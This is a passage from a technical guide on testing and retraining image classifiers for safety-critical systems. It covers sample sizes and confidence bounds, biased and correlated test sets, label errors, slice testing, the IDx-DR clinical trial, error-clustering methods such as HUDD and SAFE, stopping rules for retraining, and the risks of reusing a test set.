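The same formula applies to whole encounters. To show that the airport warning system fails in fewer than 2 of 10,000 encounters with a No Entry sign, a team would need about 15,000 encounters without a failure.

In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai arrives at a much larger number for a much looser limit. His detector may miss 10% of images, yet he calls for at least 26,393 independent samples. He uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about how far an average can stray from its true value:

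n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the tolerated gap between the measured and the true error rate, and δ is the permitted probability of a larger gap. Pai sets δ at 0.001 and ε at 0.012, which is about half the distance between his 10% requirement and the 12.4% that would just meet the target.

Part of the difference comes from the stricter confidence level. With δ at 0.05, the formula gives 12,809 samples. Most of the rest arises because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every error rate, including 50%, where results vary most from one sample to the next. Results vary less at 10%, which the exact binomial calculation accounts for. With about 1,900 images and a measured miss rate of 10%, its one-sided 95% bound is within 1.2 percentage points of the measured rate.

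When errors are rare, Hoeffding's inequality requires an impractical number of test images. A one-sided version at 95% confidence would need about 150 million error-free images to support an error limit of 1 in 10,000, compared with 30,000 for the exact method. A team counting right and wrong answers should therefore use the exact method. Both methods assume that the test images are independent and represent the images the detector will receive in use, but either assumption may be wrong.

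### Whether the test images are a fair sample

Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) argue in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction: Why You Will Never Have Enough Images* that test sets usually can't show that a classifier is safe. Confidence bounds require random sampling, but most image collections are not random samples. The people who build them choose some categories, then fill each one with images from search engines or their own photographs.

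The argument rests on a formula from survey statistics for the expected squared difference between measured and true accuracy:

E[ρ²] × (N − 1)/n × (1 − n/N) × σ²

N is the number of images the classifier could ever be given, n is the number tested, and σ² is the variance of its right and wrong answers, which is at most 1/4. The important term is ρ, the correlation between whether an image is chosen for the test and whether the classifier gets it right. If the collectors tend to choose easy images, ρ is positive. Nobody can estimate ρ from the test set alone, and in the worst case the expected error doesn't shrink as n grows.

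Goldman and Tsotsos then suppose that ρ is about 0.1 and that the test covers half of all possible images. The measured accuracy could still be off by 5 percentage points on average, no better than with a random sample of 100 images. If there are 10²⁰ possible images, half would be 5 × 10¹⁹, more than any data set will ever contain.

This calculation does not show that a real test needs half the population. By their own bound, ρ² cannot exceed n/(N − n) when the test covers less than half the population. For a million images out of 10²⁰, ρ is therefore at most one in ten million, so a correlation of 0.1 is impossible.

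Their main point still holds, though. Suppose that 10% of the pedestrians a car meets are out at night, and that its detector misses 30% of those and 2% of the others. Its true miss rate is 4.8%. If only 1% of the pedestrians in the test set are out at night, the measured rate will be close to 2.3%. Testing on a million images with that same mix would give a very tight confidence bound, but the bound would be near 2.3% instead of 4.8%.

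The best answer is to draw a random sample from the stated operating conditions. Goldman and Tsotsos concede that such a sample measures accuracy properly. Their example is every X-ray taken at one hospital in a year, which can represent the next year's X-rays there if little changes. Applying the result to other hospitals requires a further assumption. A carmaker could likewise record ordinary drives on the intended roads, pick moments at random and have people label them. The result would hold for the roads and seasons recorded, which is all an acceptance decision for stated operating conditions requires.

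If testers can't get a random sample, they can measure the miss rate by day and by night separately and weight each rate by how common those conditions are in use. In the example this recovers the 4.8%. Goldman and Tsotsos object that the weights need reliable outside data and that bias can remain within each group, for instance if all the night images come from well-lit streets. Both objections are fair, but a carmaker can find out how much its customers drive at night without labelling any images. Small groups are a bigger problem. In a test set with 1,000 pedestrians, the night miss rate would be based on 10 images, and weighting would multiply their influence by ten.

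Goldman and Tsotsos prefer to judge a classifier by how it reaches its decisions rather than by its accuracy. This still requires choosing images on which to examine those decisions, so it has the same sampling problem.

### Video frames and wrong labels

A test set taken from video contains less evidence than its number of images suggests. Suppose the 1,000 pedestrian images come from 50 encounters, with 20 frames of each. Frames of the same encounter tend to fail together, like the images of an airport sign, and survey statisticians correct for such clusters with a simple formula:

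effective number of images = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of frames per encounter, and r is the correlation between results within an encounter. The correlation ranges from 0 if the frames are independent to 1 if the detector gets all of them right or all of them wrong. The table applies this formula to the same 60 misses in 1,000 images.

| Correlation within an encounter | Effective number of images | Upper bound on the miss rate |
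|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 7.4% |
| 0.1 | 345 | 8.5% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 11.7% |
| 1 | 50 | 14.8% |

Even a weak correlation between frames from the same encounter matters. A team can estimate this correlation, r, from its own recordings, or avoid the problem by counting each encounter as one result. Adding frames from the same 50 encounters would hardly help, but adding 50 new encounters would.

Test encounters can also be too similar to each other. SMIRK's independent test used only three human figures across its 208,884 images, so it provides very little evidence about how well the detector handles variation in people's appearance, although it provides plenty about distances and walking directions.

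Wrong labels can make the result look better or worse than it should. Take again the invented test set of 10,000 images, where the classifier misses 10 of 100 pedestrians at a score cut-off of 0.5. Suppose 1% of the images are labelled wrongly. About 99 empty images are then labelled "pedestrian", almost as many as the images that really show one. The classifier correctly reports nothing in about 97 of these, so the tester counts 97 extra misses. The measured miss rate is 54% instead of 10%.

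Labelling errors that hide the detector's misses are more dangerous because nobody notices them. Suppose the labellers overlooked 50 faint pedestrians and the detector missed them too. The tester counts those images as correctly classified empty scenes. If the detector also missed 60 of the 1,000 correctly labelled pedestrians, the measured miss rate is 6%, but the true rate is 110 in 1,050, or 10.5%.

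Many teams recheck labels only where the classifier disagrees with them. This finds correct classifications that were counted as errors, but misses errors that were counted as correct because the label was wrong in the same way. The measured error rate can therefore fall but not rise. A fair check also needs a random sample of the images on which the classifier and label agree, preferably relabelled by someone who hasn't seen either answer.

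### Good averages and bad slices

Even a large test with a tight bound can miss a serious weakness. Suppose a detector is tested on 4,000 pedestrian images, 3,800 taken by day and 200 at night.

| Slice | Images | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 3,800 | 76 | 2% |
| Night | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| All | 4,000 | 156 | 3.9% |

The upper bound for the whole test set is 4.4%, well below the 7% limit, but the detector misses two in five pedestrians at night. If the limit applied only to the average, the detector would pass even on a test set that matched the operating conditions perfectly.

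Applying the limit to each slice takes far more images. A slice needs at least 42 images, all classified correctly, to show a miss rate below 7%. Covering the 1,728 combinations of conditions in Hawkins's traffic-sign example would take at least 72,576 images for one type of sign, more than his whole data set contains.

Good detectors can also fail on small slices. A detector can pass a 50-image slice only if it misses nothing, and one with a true miss rate of 3% does that 22% of the time. Testing many slices makes it more likely that a detector passes one by luck. If its true miss rate were right at the limit on each of 20 slices, it would have a 64% chance of passing at least one.

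Teams can therefore apply the limit to only a few slices. They should choose these from the hazard analysis, and they need to collect enough images for each. For a car, night, rain and partly hidden pedestrians would be obvious choices. Teams can still check the other slices for weaknesses, but finding no errors in a dozen images does not show that a slice is safe.

### Weighting errors by how often they occur in use

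Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, take the idea of weighting much further. They want to estimate the probability that a classifier gets the next input in operation wrong. To do so they divide the space of possible inputs into small cells and add up the cells' error rates, each multiplied by the probability that an input falls in that cell:

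λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ

Opᵢ is the probability of an input in cell i, and λᵢ is the error rate there. Suppose there were only three cells, which accounted for 70%, 25% and 5% of inputs and had error rates of 0.1%, 1% and 20%. The overall rate would be 0.07% + 0.25% + 1%, or 1.32%. A plain average of the three rates would give about 7%.

Dong and colleagues demonstrate the method on a toy problem in which each input is a point in a square and belongs to one of two classes, which could stand for red and green traffic lights. The method has four steps.

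1. They choose the size of the cells. Points of different classes are always some minimum distance apart in the data, so a small enough cell should contain only one class. Here that gives 250 × 250 cells.
2. They estimate how often inputs fall in each cell. A standard technique, kernel density estimation, places a small smooth bump on every recorded point and adds the bumps together.
3. They test the classifier on random points inside each cell. The correct label comes from the recorded data in that cell. If there are none, the classifier's own majority answer serves as the label. A cell with data from both classes gets an error rate of 100%, to be cautious.
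4. They combine the results with the formula, and carry the uncertainty of each estimate through to an upper bound on λ.

In the toy problem, the plain average over cells is 0.30% and the weighted figure is 0.49%. The weighted figure is higher because the classifier makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between the classes, where inputs are also most common.

However, the ordinary test error was 1.8%, nearly four times the weighted figure. If the test points came from the same distribution as the inputs in operation, the two numbers estimate the same thing and should be close. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to the classifier's robustness, since small changes to an input rarely change its answer. Their rule for empty cells may also contribute, because if the classifier is wrong throughout an empty cell, they use its wrong answer as the label and record the cell's error rate as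 zero.

They also report an upper bound of 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. Their formula gives this bound only if the figures they list as variances are actually standard deviations. If the figures are variances, the bound is about 0.9%.

Photographs have too many possible cells to test them all. Dong and colleagues therefore use a second network to compress each image to a small set of numbers (8 or 16 in their experiments) and estimate frequencies in that smaller space. They then test a random selection of cells, each consisting of one image and slightly altered versions of it.

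They tried this on a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and other equipment in a tank with six kinds of object. They used a fault tree to trace how a wrong label could bring the vehicle too close to the equipment, but they had no numerical target. They suggest basing one on the performance of human divers and remote operators, though they note that a lack of data could prevent this. The estimated error rate settled as they tested more cells and fell after adversarial training, in which developers train a network on images altered to fool it.

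The second case was a real wheeled robot that recognised five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training cut the detector's mean average precision, a summary of accuracy, from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the estimates suggested that this training could make the system less reliable. In both cases, the evidence is that the estimate stabilises as the number of cells grows. This doesn't show that the estimate is correct. Checking that would require comparing it with errors counted over a long period of use.

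Dong and colleagues state their seven assumptions openly:

1. A minimum distance separates inputs of different classes, and the available data are enough to estimate it.
2. The data represent what the system will meet in operation.
3. All inputs in a cell have the same correct label.
4. The classifier does better than chance in every cell.
5. Inputs are spread evenly within a cell.
6. The estimates for different cells are independent.
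7. For images, the choice of cells to test is the main source of uncertainty, and the rest is negligible.

The second assumption matters most for safety. The paper acknowledges that it may fail, since developers often collect equal numbers of each class regardless of how often each appears in use. It suggests reweighting the data or adding simulated images. The fourth assumption fails where a classifier is most dangerous. The fifth treats the variation around an image as random pixel noise, but real variation comes from fog, glare and dirt on the lens.

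The formula is the useful part for most teams. They can apply it to a dozen slices such as rain or night, using labels that people have checked and frequencies from driving records. The result is coarser, but an assessor can check every number in it.

### A threshold tested in clinics

One medical trial tested an image classifier against a threshold fixed in advance. The classifier, IDx-DR, examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage that can lead to blindness, and decides without a doctor whether a patient has more than a mild form. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial, which tested IDx-DR on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care practices in the United States.

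The company that makes IDx-DR paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software before the trial began and withheld the results from the company until it ended. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures for the system after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took better pictures covering more than twice the area of retina, and three expert readers graded these without knowing the system's answer. Each patient counted as one result, so the four photographs per person did not inflate the sample size.

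Medical studies report sensitivity, which is one minus the miss rate, and specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the system clears. The trial would succeed only if it showed that sensitivity was above 75% and specificity above 77.5%, each at a one-sided 2.5% significance level. The planners expected the system to reach 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity, and used these values to calculate the sample size.

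| | Had to exceed | Planned for | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

The figures come from the 819 patients who had both a usable result and an expert grading. IDx-DR detected the disease in 173 of the 198 patients who had it and missed 25. Abràmoff and colleagues write that it exceeded its endpoints of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. The whole confidence interval for specificity is above 82.5%. For sensitivity, the estimate is above 85% but the interval extends below it, and a system with a true sensitivity of 85% would miss 25 or fewer of 198 cases about one time in five. The trial shows convincingly that sensitivity is above 75%, but not that it is above 85%.

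Patients without a result could have changed the outcome. Forty had no complete expert grading, and even if the system had been wrong about all of them, sensitivity would have been 80.7%, with an interval starting at 76.7%. The system rejected the photographs of another 33, 10 of whom had the disease. Counting those 10 as missed would lower sensitivity to 83%. The harm from rejected photographs depends on whether the clinic refers those patients to a specialist, as it should.

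The mix of patients mattered less. Partway through, the organisers began recruiting people with high blood sugar to find enough cases, which probably raised the share of severe disease. IDx-DR found 37 of the 38 patients with sight-threatening disease and 136 of the 160 with less severe disease. If severe cases had been half as common, its sensitivity would have been about 86%.

A nearly identical system had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory data set, a miss rate of 3% compared with 13% in the clinic. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop in sensitivity mainly to stricter expert grading, less experienced photographers and less selective choice of patients. The difference is a strong argument for testing under the conditions of use. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR partly because of the trial. More than 1,000 clinics use IDx-DR, according to the manufacturer's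 count cited in *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*.

Later results depend heavily on how clinics take the photographs. In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) tested the system on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital between 2020 and 2021. They did not widen patients' pupils with eye drops or let staff retake rejected photographs, both of which the trial had allowed. IDx-DR gave a result for only 63.4% of patients, compared with 96.1% in the trial.

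Among patients with a result, it detected 94.4% of severe cases. But the sickest patients were the most likely to have no result and so be left out of the accuracy figures. Staff could not get a full set of images from 10.5% of all patients and 37% of those with severe disease in the left eye. Goldman and Tsotsos warn about this correlation.

Hunfeld and colleagues also found that IDx-DR reported disease in 30.5% of the patients whom ophthalmologists had judged free of it. This rate counts a report of mild disease as an error, which the trial did not, so it can't be compared with the trial's specificity. The reference standard was also weaker, because only one ophthalmologist examined each patient and even experts agree only moderately on the grades.

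In a Dutch study described in the review *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026), the sensitivity of IDx-DR ranged from 79% to 91%, depending on which grading standard the researchers used. An acceptance threshold for a medical classifier therefore has to include the grading standard as well as the number. Most research on such systems measures accuracy rather than patient outcomes, according to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* (2026), so there is much less evidence on how many people keep their sight because of them.

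## Retraining when the classifier falls short

When a classifier fails a test, developers usually train it on more images like the ones it got wrong. This may take several rounds, and sometimes it doesn't work at all. People have to label new images in every round, so a team needs a good way to choose which images to add and a way to recognise when more images won't help.

### The steps of the loop

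*Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) describes how engineers retrain networks at IEE, a company that makes sensors for monitoring drivers. They train a network, test it on labelled images and collect the errors. If there are too many, they gather and label a new batch of images and add the ones the network gets wrong to the training set, often copying each one several times to give it more weight. Then they retrain the network and test it again. The errors they study should come from the development test data, never from the final test set.

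The new images can come from a simulator or from real driving. A simulator produces hundreds of images in a few hours and labels them automatically, since the program already contains the direction of the eye. People have to label real images by hand, but real images show things the simulator leaves out and tend to expose more errors in a network trained on simulated images. IEE trains on both kinds and considers real images essential for testing.

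Developers can continue training from the old weights (the network's internal numbers), which is the usual practice at IEE, or start from scratch. Starting from scratch takes a full training run, but it may be worthwhile if the team has corrected many wrong labels, because the old weights still reflect those errors. In either case, the original images should stay in the training set. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn in *SafeFix* that training further on only the images a model got wrong can make it worse on images it used to get right.

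### Grouping errors with heatmaps

The hardest step is working out what the errors have in common. One of IEE's networks classifies pictures of a driver's eye by which of eight directions the driver is looking in. The simulator that produced its test images picks the head angle uniformly between 160 degrees (far right) and 220 degrees (far left). At the extremes, one eye is barely visible and the network may well be wrong. But only about 3.3% of the images (some 4,400 of 132,630) are within one degree of either extreme. The network made 5,371 errors, an accuracy of 95.95%, so it could have misclassified every one of those images and still had the same accuracy.

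Fahmy and colleagues developed a method called HUDD to make such causes visible. It has six steps.

1. For every image the network got wrong, HUDD calculates how much each neuron in an inner layer contributed to the output, by working backwards from that output. The result is a heatmap of the layer.
2. It measures the distance between every pair of heatmaps.
3. It puts each image in its own cluster, then keeps merging the clusters that are most alike. It stops where splitting the images more finely would bring little benefit. It does this for each layer and keeps the layer with the tightest clusters.
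4. Engineers look at a few images from each cluster and work out the cause.
5. HUDD compares a large pool of new, unlabelled images with the clusters and selects those closest to them.
6. People label the selected images, and HUDD retrains the network from its old weights on the old and new images together.

The distance between heatmaps a and b is the ordinary Euclidean one:

d(a, b) = √ Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²

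Suppose a layer had only three neurons. Heatmaps of (0.9, 0.1, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) are 0.14 apart, so the two errors probably have the same cause. A third heatmap of (0.1, 0.9, 0.7) is 1.24 away from the first, so its error probably has a different cause. Real layers are far larger, and one of those used here has 43,264 values. Fahmy and colleagues chose inner layers over pixels because inner layers filter out details such as the background.

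HUDD found 16 clusters among the gaze detector's errors. If engineers look at five images from each, they inspect 80 images instead of 5,371. In some clusters the pupil was barely visible, and in others the eye was looking almost exactly between two of the eight directions. One cluster contained images of eyes looking straight ahead, for which the network had no label.

The number of new images HUDD selects for a cluster is:

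test set size × 0.3 × error rate × the cluster's share of the errors

For each cluster of errors, HUDD selects new images equal to 30% of the number of errors in the cluster. For the gaze detector, it selected 1,615 images from a pool of 72,500, then copied images in the smaller clusters until all 16 had 262 each. A rare cause with only ten errors would get three new images, each copied about 87 times. Copying gives the rare cause more weight but adds no information about it. A team worried about a rare cause, such as extreme head turns, should collect many more images of it than the 30% rule provides.

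### How much the retraining gained

Fahmy and colleagues compared HUDD with two simpler methods that also start from a random selection of new images. One trains only on the images the network gets wrong, and the other trains on the whole selection. All three methods required people to label the same number of images. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs.

| Network | Clusters | Before | Better of the simpler methods | HUDD |
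|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 16 | 95.95% | 95.80% | 96.23% |
| Eyes open or closed | 14 | 88.03% | 92.33% | 94.41% |
| Head pose | 17 | 44.07% | 66.73% | 68.13% |
| Face landmarks | 71 | 44.99% | 73.83% | 75.23% |
| Traffic signs | 20 | 81.65% | 92.73% | 93.03% |
| Eyeglasses | 14 | 84.12% | 96.67% | 97.04% |

Retraining with HUDD raised accuracy by 0.28 to 30.24 percentage points, but most of this gain came from retraining itself. HUDD beat the better of the simpler methods by only 0.3 to 2.1 points, with the largest lead on the network that checks whether the eyes are open. The gaze detector was the only network that the simpler methods made worse. Each added roughly 200 errors to its 5,371, while HUDD removed about 370. Retraining on poorly chosen images can therefore make a good network slightly worse.

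The head-pose and landmark networks probably improved the most because the new images, which all three methods used, came from two more faces. The two networks had trained on only six simulated faces, and Fahmy and colleagues tested them on a seventh. Even after retraining, the head-pose network was wrong about 32% of the time, which is far too often for a safety function.

Some of the gain may also have come from the additional training. The results table lists an average of only about 13 errors found by the first of the simpler methods among the 481 new head-pose images. That figure may be a mistake, since a network with 44% accuracy should get about 270 of them wrong. If the figure is correct, 13 images copied many times raised accuracy by 22.7 points. None of the methods continued training on the old images alone, so the experiment can't show how much that would have achieved.

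The accuracy figures come from the same test set that HUDD used to form its clusters. HUDD selects retraining images that resemble that set's errors, so a fresh test set would probably show a smaller gain.

### Grouping errors by appearance

HUDD needs access to the network's inner layers, which a company that buys its network from a supplier may not have. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) presents an alternative called SAFE. A separate, general-purpose network, trained on a large collection of photographs, converts each misclassified image into 512 numbers describing its appearance. SAFE reduces these to 256, treats each region where many images lie close together as a cluster, and discards isolated images as noise.

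For the gaze detector, describing the new images took about three minutes, compared with 65 minutes for HUDD's heatmaps, and used about a thousandth of the memory. Accuracy after retraining was 0.1 to 3.9 points higher than with HUDD, and the difference was statistically significant for five of the six networks.

SAFE found more of the likely causes of error than HUDD did, even though HUDD's heatmaps show what the failing network responded to and SAFE uses only how the images look. Attaoui and colleagues listed conditions likely to cause errors, such as an extreme head turn, and checked whether each had its own cluster. For the gaze detector, SAFE's clusters covered 92% of the conditions in a typical run and HUDD's covered 71%. HUDD had a cluster for heads turned far to the right but none for heads turned far to the left, although Fahmy and colleagues had used extreme head turns to explain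 why HUDD was needed. All the listed conditions were visible in the images, however, which may favour a method that groups images by appearance.

SAFE can miss rare causes of error. In the head-pose example, a dense region needed at least nine images, so SAFE could discard a cause with only five errors as noise. Engineers should look through the discarded images by hand. SAFE also ignores new images that resemble none of the known errors, on the assumption that they won't improve the test result. This is reasonable only if the test set already contains every important cause of error.

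A cluster is useful for safety analysis only if people can tell what it shows. Attaoui and colleagues asked 19 doctoral students to identify what the images in a cluster had in common. With five images, 89% of the answers were correct, compared with 84% for ten and 74% for fifteen. The differences were not statistically significant, but five images seem to be enough. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023), a larger comparison by researchers who had worked on these methods, introduced known causes of failure such as poor lighting. With the best combinations of techniques, an average of 94.3% of the images in a cluster shared one cause, and the clusters captured 96.7% of the causes.

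### Naming the groups automatically

Newer methods describe the groups using models that handle both images and text. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) starts with the descriptions and then forms the groups. It uses a GPT model to list properties that might cause errors, such as the object's colour, background clutter or image sharpness, and to label every image with them. A program then goes through the combinations of properties, drops those with fewer than ten images, and reports the groups where the classifier does much worse than average.

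In a test on five kinds of bear, including teddy bears, this produced 1,086 weak slices for one small classifier. A slice counted as weak if the classifier's accuracy on it was at least 20 points below its overall accuracy of about 78%. The classifier tended to confuse white teddy bears that weren't holding anything with polar bears. An engineer can act on a description like that, but some of the slices will be weak only by chance. A slice of ten images would be weak if the classifier got five or fewer right, which would happen about one time in 20 even if it were equally accurate on every slice.

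The slices helped in choosing new training images. Chen and colleagues measured the effect on test images that they had not used to find the slices.

| Task | Before | Random new images | Images chosen with HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bears (accuracy) | 0.780 | 0.817 | 0.839 |
| Estimating body pose (average precision) | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.839 |
| Detecting objects (mean average precision) | 0.651 | 0.655 | 0.683 |

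Random images gave well over half of the improvement for the bears but only about an eighth for object detection, so careful selection mattered much more there.

Detectors also need different descriptions of their errors. *VISLIX* (2025) points out that most slice-finding methods treat the image as a whole, while a detector's errors depend on one object and its surroundings. *GH-ESD* (2025), by researchers at Apple, addresses this by using a language model to propose reasons for failure, which can include relations between objects. A second model finds the objects that fit each proposal. A statistical test then checks whether errors are more common among those objects, which is a sensible safeguard against slices that look weak by chance.

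Once developers know which group the classifier handles poorly, they can also generate training images for that group. Xu and colleagues start with a real training photograph and use an image generator to change one or more properties, such as hair colour, while keeping the outline and the label. A vision-language model then checks the generated images and rejects 20% to 30% of them. For a classifier that detects whether someone is wearing lipstick, adding 1,000 generated images to 80,000 real ones raised accuracy from 90.68% to 91.69% and reduced the number of rare groups with below-average accuracy from ten to four.

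The gains for individual groups can come from very few images. In a second experiment, with everyday objects, accuracy on items with a fabric texture rose from 65.85% to 75.61%. These percentages fit a group of 41 images, with 31 classified correctly instead of 27, or a small multiple of those numbers. Xu and colleagues also measured the improvement on the same images they had used to find the weak groups, so it may be smaller on new images.

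### Choosing which images to label

A carmaker may have millions of unlabelled images from its test drives. A common approach is to label the ones the classifier is least certain about. According to *A Highly Efficient Diversity-based Input Selection for DNN Improvement Using VLMs* (2026), this tends to select images near the boundary between two classes. Many of these may be nearly alike, such as successive frames of the same half-hidden pedestrian. The paper's method uses a vision-language model to list the concepts in each image, then uses those concepts to measure how varied a selection is.

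The best way to select images depends on the purpose. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) recommends images that differ most from what the classifier has learned if the aim is to find errors. For retraining, it recommends a varied selection when the team can afford to label many images. To repair particular faults in image classifiers, it recommends clustering images with a general-purpose network and the same density-based method that SAFE uses, then retraining for each cluster. A carmaker that adapts an existing model to a new country or camera can also use the old model's behaviour as a clue to errors. *MetaSel* (2025) presents a method for finding errors in such adapted models and reports that it consistently outperformed the alternatives.

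### When more images won't help

The gaze detector's clusters show why engineers should look at the errors before collecting more images. If an eyelid hides the pupil, the image doesn't contain the information the detector needs, and more images like it won't supply that information. Engineers can check for this by showing the images to people. If they can't tell where the driver is looking either, the problem is probably the camera.

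The network misclassified images of eyes looking straight ahead for a different reason. It could choose from only eight directions, none of them straight ahead, so every answer was wrong. Developers had to add a ninth label. Attaoui and colleagues advise engineers to look for such basic faults before retraining.

Labels can also limit what retraining can achieve. When a driver looks almost midway between two directions, a simulator can still assign a label from the angle, but people labelling real photographs will often disagree. Suppose the labels for 10% of the images are no better than a coin toss between two directions. A perfect classifier would match only half of those labels, so its measured accuracy would be about 95%. If the acceptance threshold is an error rate of 3%, retraining cannot meet it. The team needs clearer labelling rules, or a requirement that doesn't count harmless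 confusion between neighbouring directions as an error.

Comparing the errors of several networks can help show whether they come from a difficult task or a gap in the training data. Chen and colleagues found that the worst tenth of slices for four object detectors overlapped by 86% on average, compared with only 31% for three image classifiers. They conclude that the detectors' errors probably come from the difficulty of the task, for instance small or partly hidden objects, while the classifiers' errors come more from their training data. High overlap is useful evidence of a difficult task but not proof, because detectors trained on similar data would share its gaps. One of the four detectors also improved noticeably after further training on 500 well-chosen images.

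Sometimes adding more generated images barely improves accuracy. In the lipstick experiment, accuracy was 91.69% with 1,000 generated images and 91.71% with 10,000. Adding images of a group the classifier has no trouble with can even lower accuracy. One network had trouble with yellow hair but not with red. Adding images of yellow hair raised its accuracy on yellow hair by 5.14 points, while adding images of red hair lowered its accuracy on red hair by 0.81 points.

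### Changing the system instead

If retraining can't fix an error, the team has to change the system or how people use it. The quickest change is often to narrow the operating conditions. For example, the gaze detector could be set to give no answer when the driver's head is turned too far. But the system would then have to estimate how far the head is turned, and IEE's head-pose network was right only 68% of the time even after retraining. This restriction would also exclude drivers who have turned away from the road, and they are the ones the system most needs to detect.

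A second sensor helps if it works where the first one fails. Another camera on the far side of the dashboard might capture an eye that the first one can't, but it wouldn't help with a driver wearing dark glasses if both cameras use visible light. The team would have to test the two together to find out whether they fail under the same conditions.

Redesign can range from adding a label to replacing the network. Attaoui and colleagues suggest adding layers or changing the architecture if retraining doesn't improve accuracy enough. It may be simpler to change what the system has to recognise. For example, a distraction warning system could alert the driver when their head is turned far to one side for several seconds, wherever their eyes are pointing.

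### Writing a stopping rule

Before retraining begins, a team can write down when it will stop and what it will do then, so that it doesn't keep adding rounds after disappointing results. Fahmy et al. and Attaoui et al. tested only one round of retraining, so their results give little guidance on how many to allow.

Suppose a pedestrian detector has to show a miss rate below 7% on a final test set of 1,000 pedestrian images. As calculated earlier, it may miss no more than 56 of them. A detector with a true miss rate of 5% would pass about four times in five, so 5% is a sensible target for the development data. The team could then agree on the following rule:

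1. Go to the final test once the miss rate on the 2,000 pedestrian images in the development data is 5% or lower, which means at most 100 misses, and every slice named in the hazard analysis is within its own limit.
2. Allow at most four rounds of retraining.
3. Stop earlier if the remaining rounds would not reach the target at the pace of the last one.
4. Reject any new version that does clearly worse on one of the named slices, even if its overall result is better.
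5. If the loop ends without reaching the target, the safety engineer decides between narrower operating conditions, another sensor and a redesign. Nobody may loosen the acceptance threshold to fit the result.

The figures below are an invented example.

| Round | Misses in 2,000 images | Miss rate | Fewer misses than before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 240 | 12% | |
| 1 | 170 | 8.5% | 70 |
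| 2 | 144 | 7.2% | 26 |
| 3 | 134 | 6.7% | 10 |

After the second round, two more rounds at the same pace would reduce misses to 92, so the team continues. After the third, one more round would leave 124 misses, so the team stops.

Even the improvement of 10 in the third round may be due to chance. Suppose the new version found 40 pedestrians that the old one had missed, but missed 30 that the old one had found. If the two versions were equally good, either would be equally likely to be the one that was right on each of these 70 images, and the new version would still lead by 10 or more about one time in seven. Teams should therefore record both the new finds and the new misses in every round. They should also examine the 30 new misses separately, because these may all come from one slice.

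## How repeated retraining and retesting weakens the evidence

A confidence bound applies to one test of one classifier. If a team retrains after each failure and repeats the final test, a version may eventually pass without being good enough, either by luck or because the developers used the test images to decide what to train on. Even when every test is sound, a series of updates that each reduce accuracy slightly can add up to a large loss.

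### Passing by luck

Suppose the acceptance threshold is a miss rate of 7%, the final test set has 1,000 pedestrian images, and a candidate passes if it misses 70 or fewer. A candidate with a true miss rate of 8% should fail. It would miss 80 images on average, but about 13% of the time it would miss 70 or fewer and pass.

Now suppose the team tests twenty candidates, each with a true miss rate of 8%, and their results are independent. The chance that all twenty fail is 0.87²⁰, or about 6%. So there is about a 94% chance that at least one passes and the team releases a detector that is no better than the other nineteen.

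Requiring the upper confidence bound to be below 7%, which allows at most 56 misses, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

| True miss rate of every candidate | One candidate passes (70 misses allowed) | At least one of twenty | One candidate passes (56 misses allowed) | At least one of twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 13% | 94% | 0.2% | 4% |
| 7.5% | 30% | 99.9% | 1.1% | 20% |
| Just over 7% | 53% | almost 100% | 4.4% | 59% |

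The bound works well against candidates that are clearly too weak, but when candidates are just over the limit, twenty attempts raise the risk of wrongly accepting one from 4.4% to more than 50%.

Real candidates are less likely than independent ones to produce a lucky pass, because versions of the same network tend to miss the same images. If all twenty missed exactly the same ones, the chance of a lucky pass would stay at 13%. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 classifiers on ImageNet photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. That implies a correlation of about 0.6 between their errors. With the same correlation, the chance that at least one of the twenty pedestrian detectors passes with 70 misses or fewer falls from 94% to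 about 53%. Retrained versions of a single network are probably more alike than the classifiers in that study, and at a correlation of 0.8 the chance is about 38%.

A large test set can also reliably measure a very large number of classifiers, provided the results don't influence which classifiers are tested next. Mania and colleagues calculate that 50,000 images are enough to measure 257,397 classifiers of typical ImageNet accuracy, with a 95% probability that every measurement is within one percentage point of the true accuracy. Accounting for the similarity between classifiers raises that number about fourfold.

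The guarantee is much weaker if developers use each result to choose the next candidate. For k candidates and n images, the worst-case error then grows with √(k/n) instead of √(log(k)/n). Going from 20 to 2,000 candidates multiplies √(k/n) by 10, but √(log(k)/n) by only 1.6.

### When test errors steer the training

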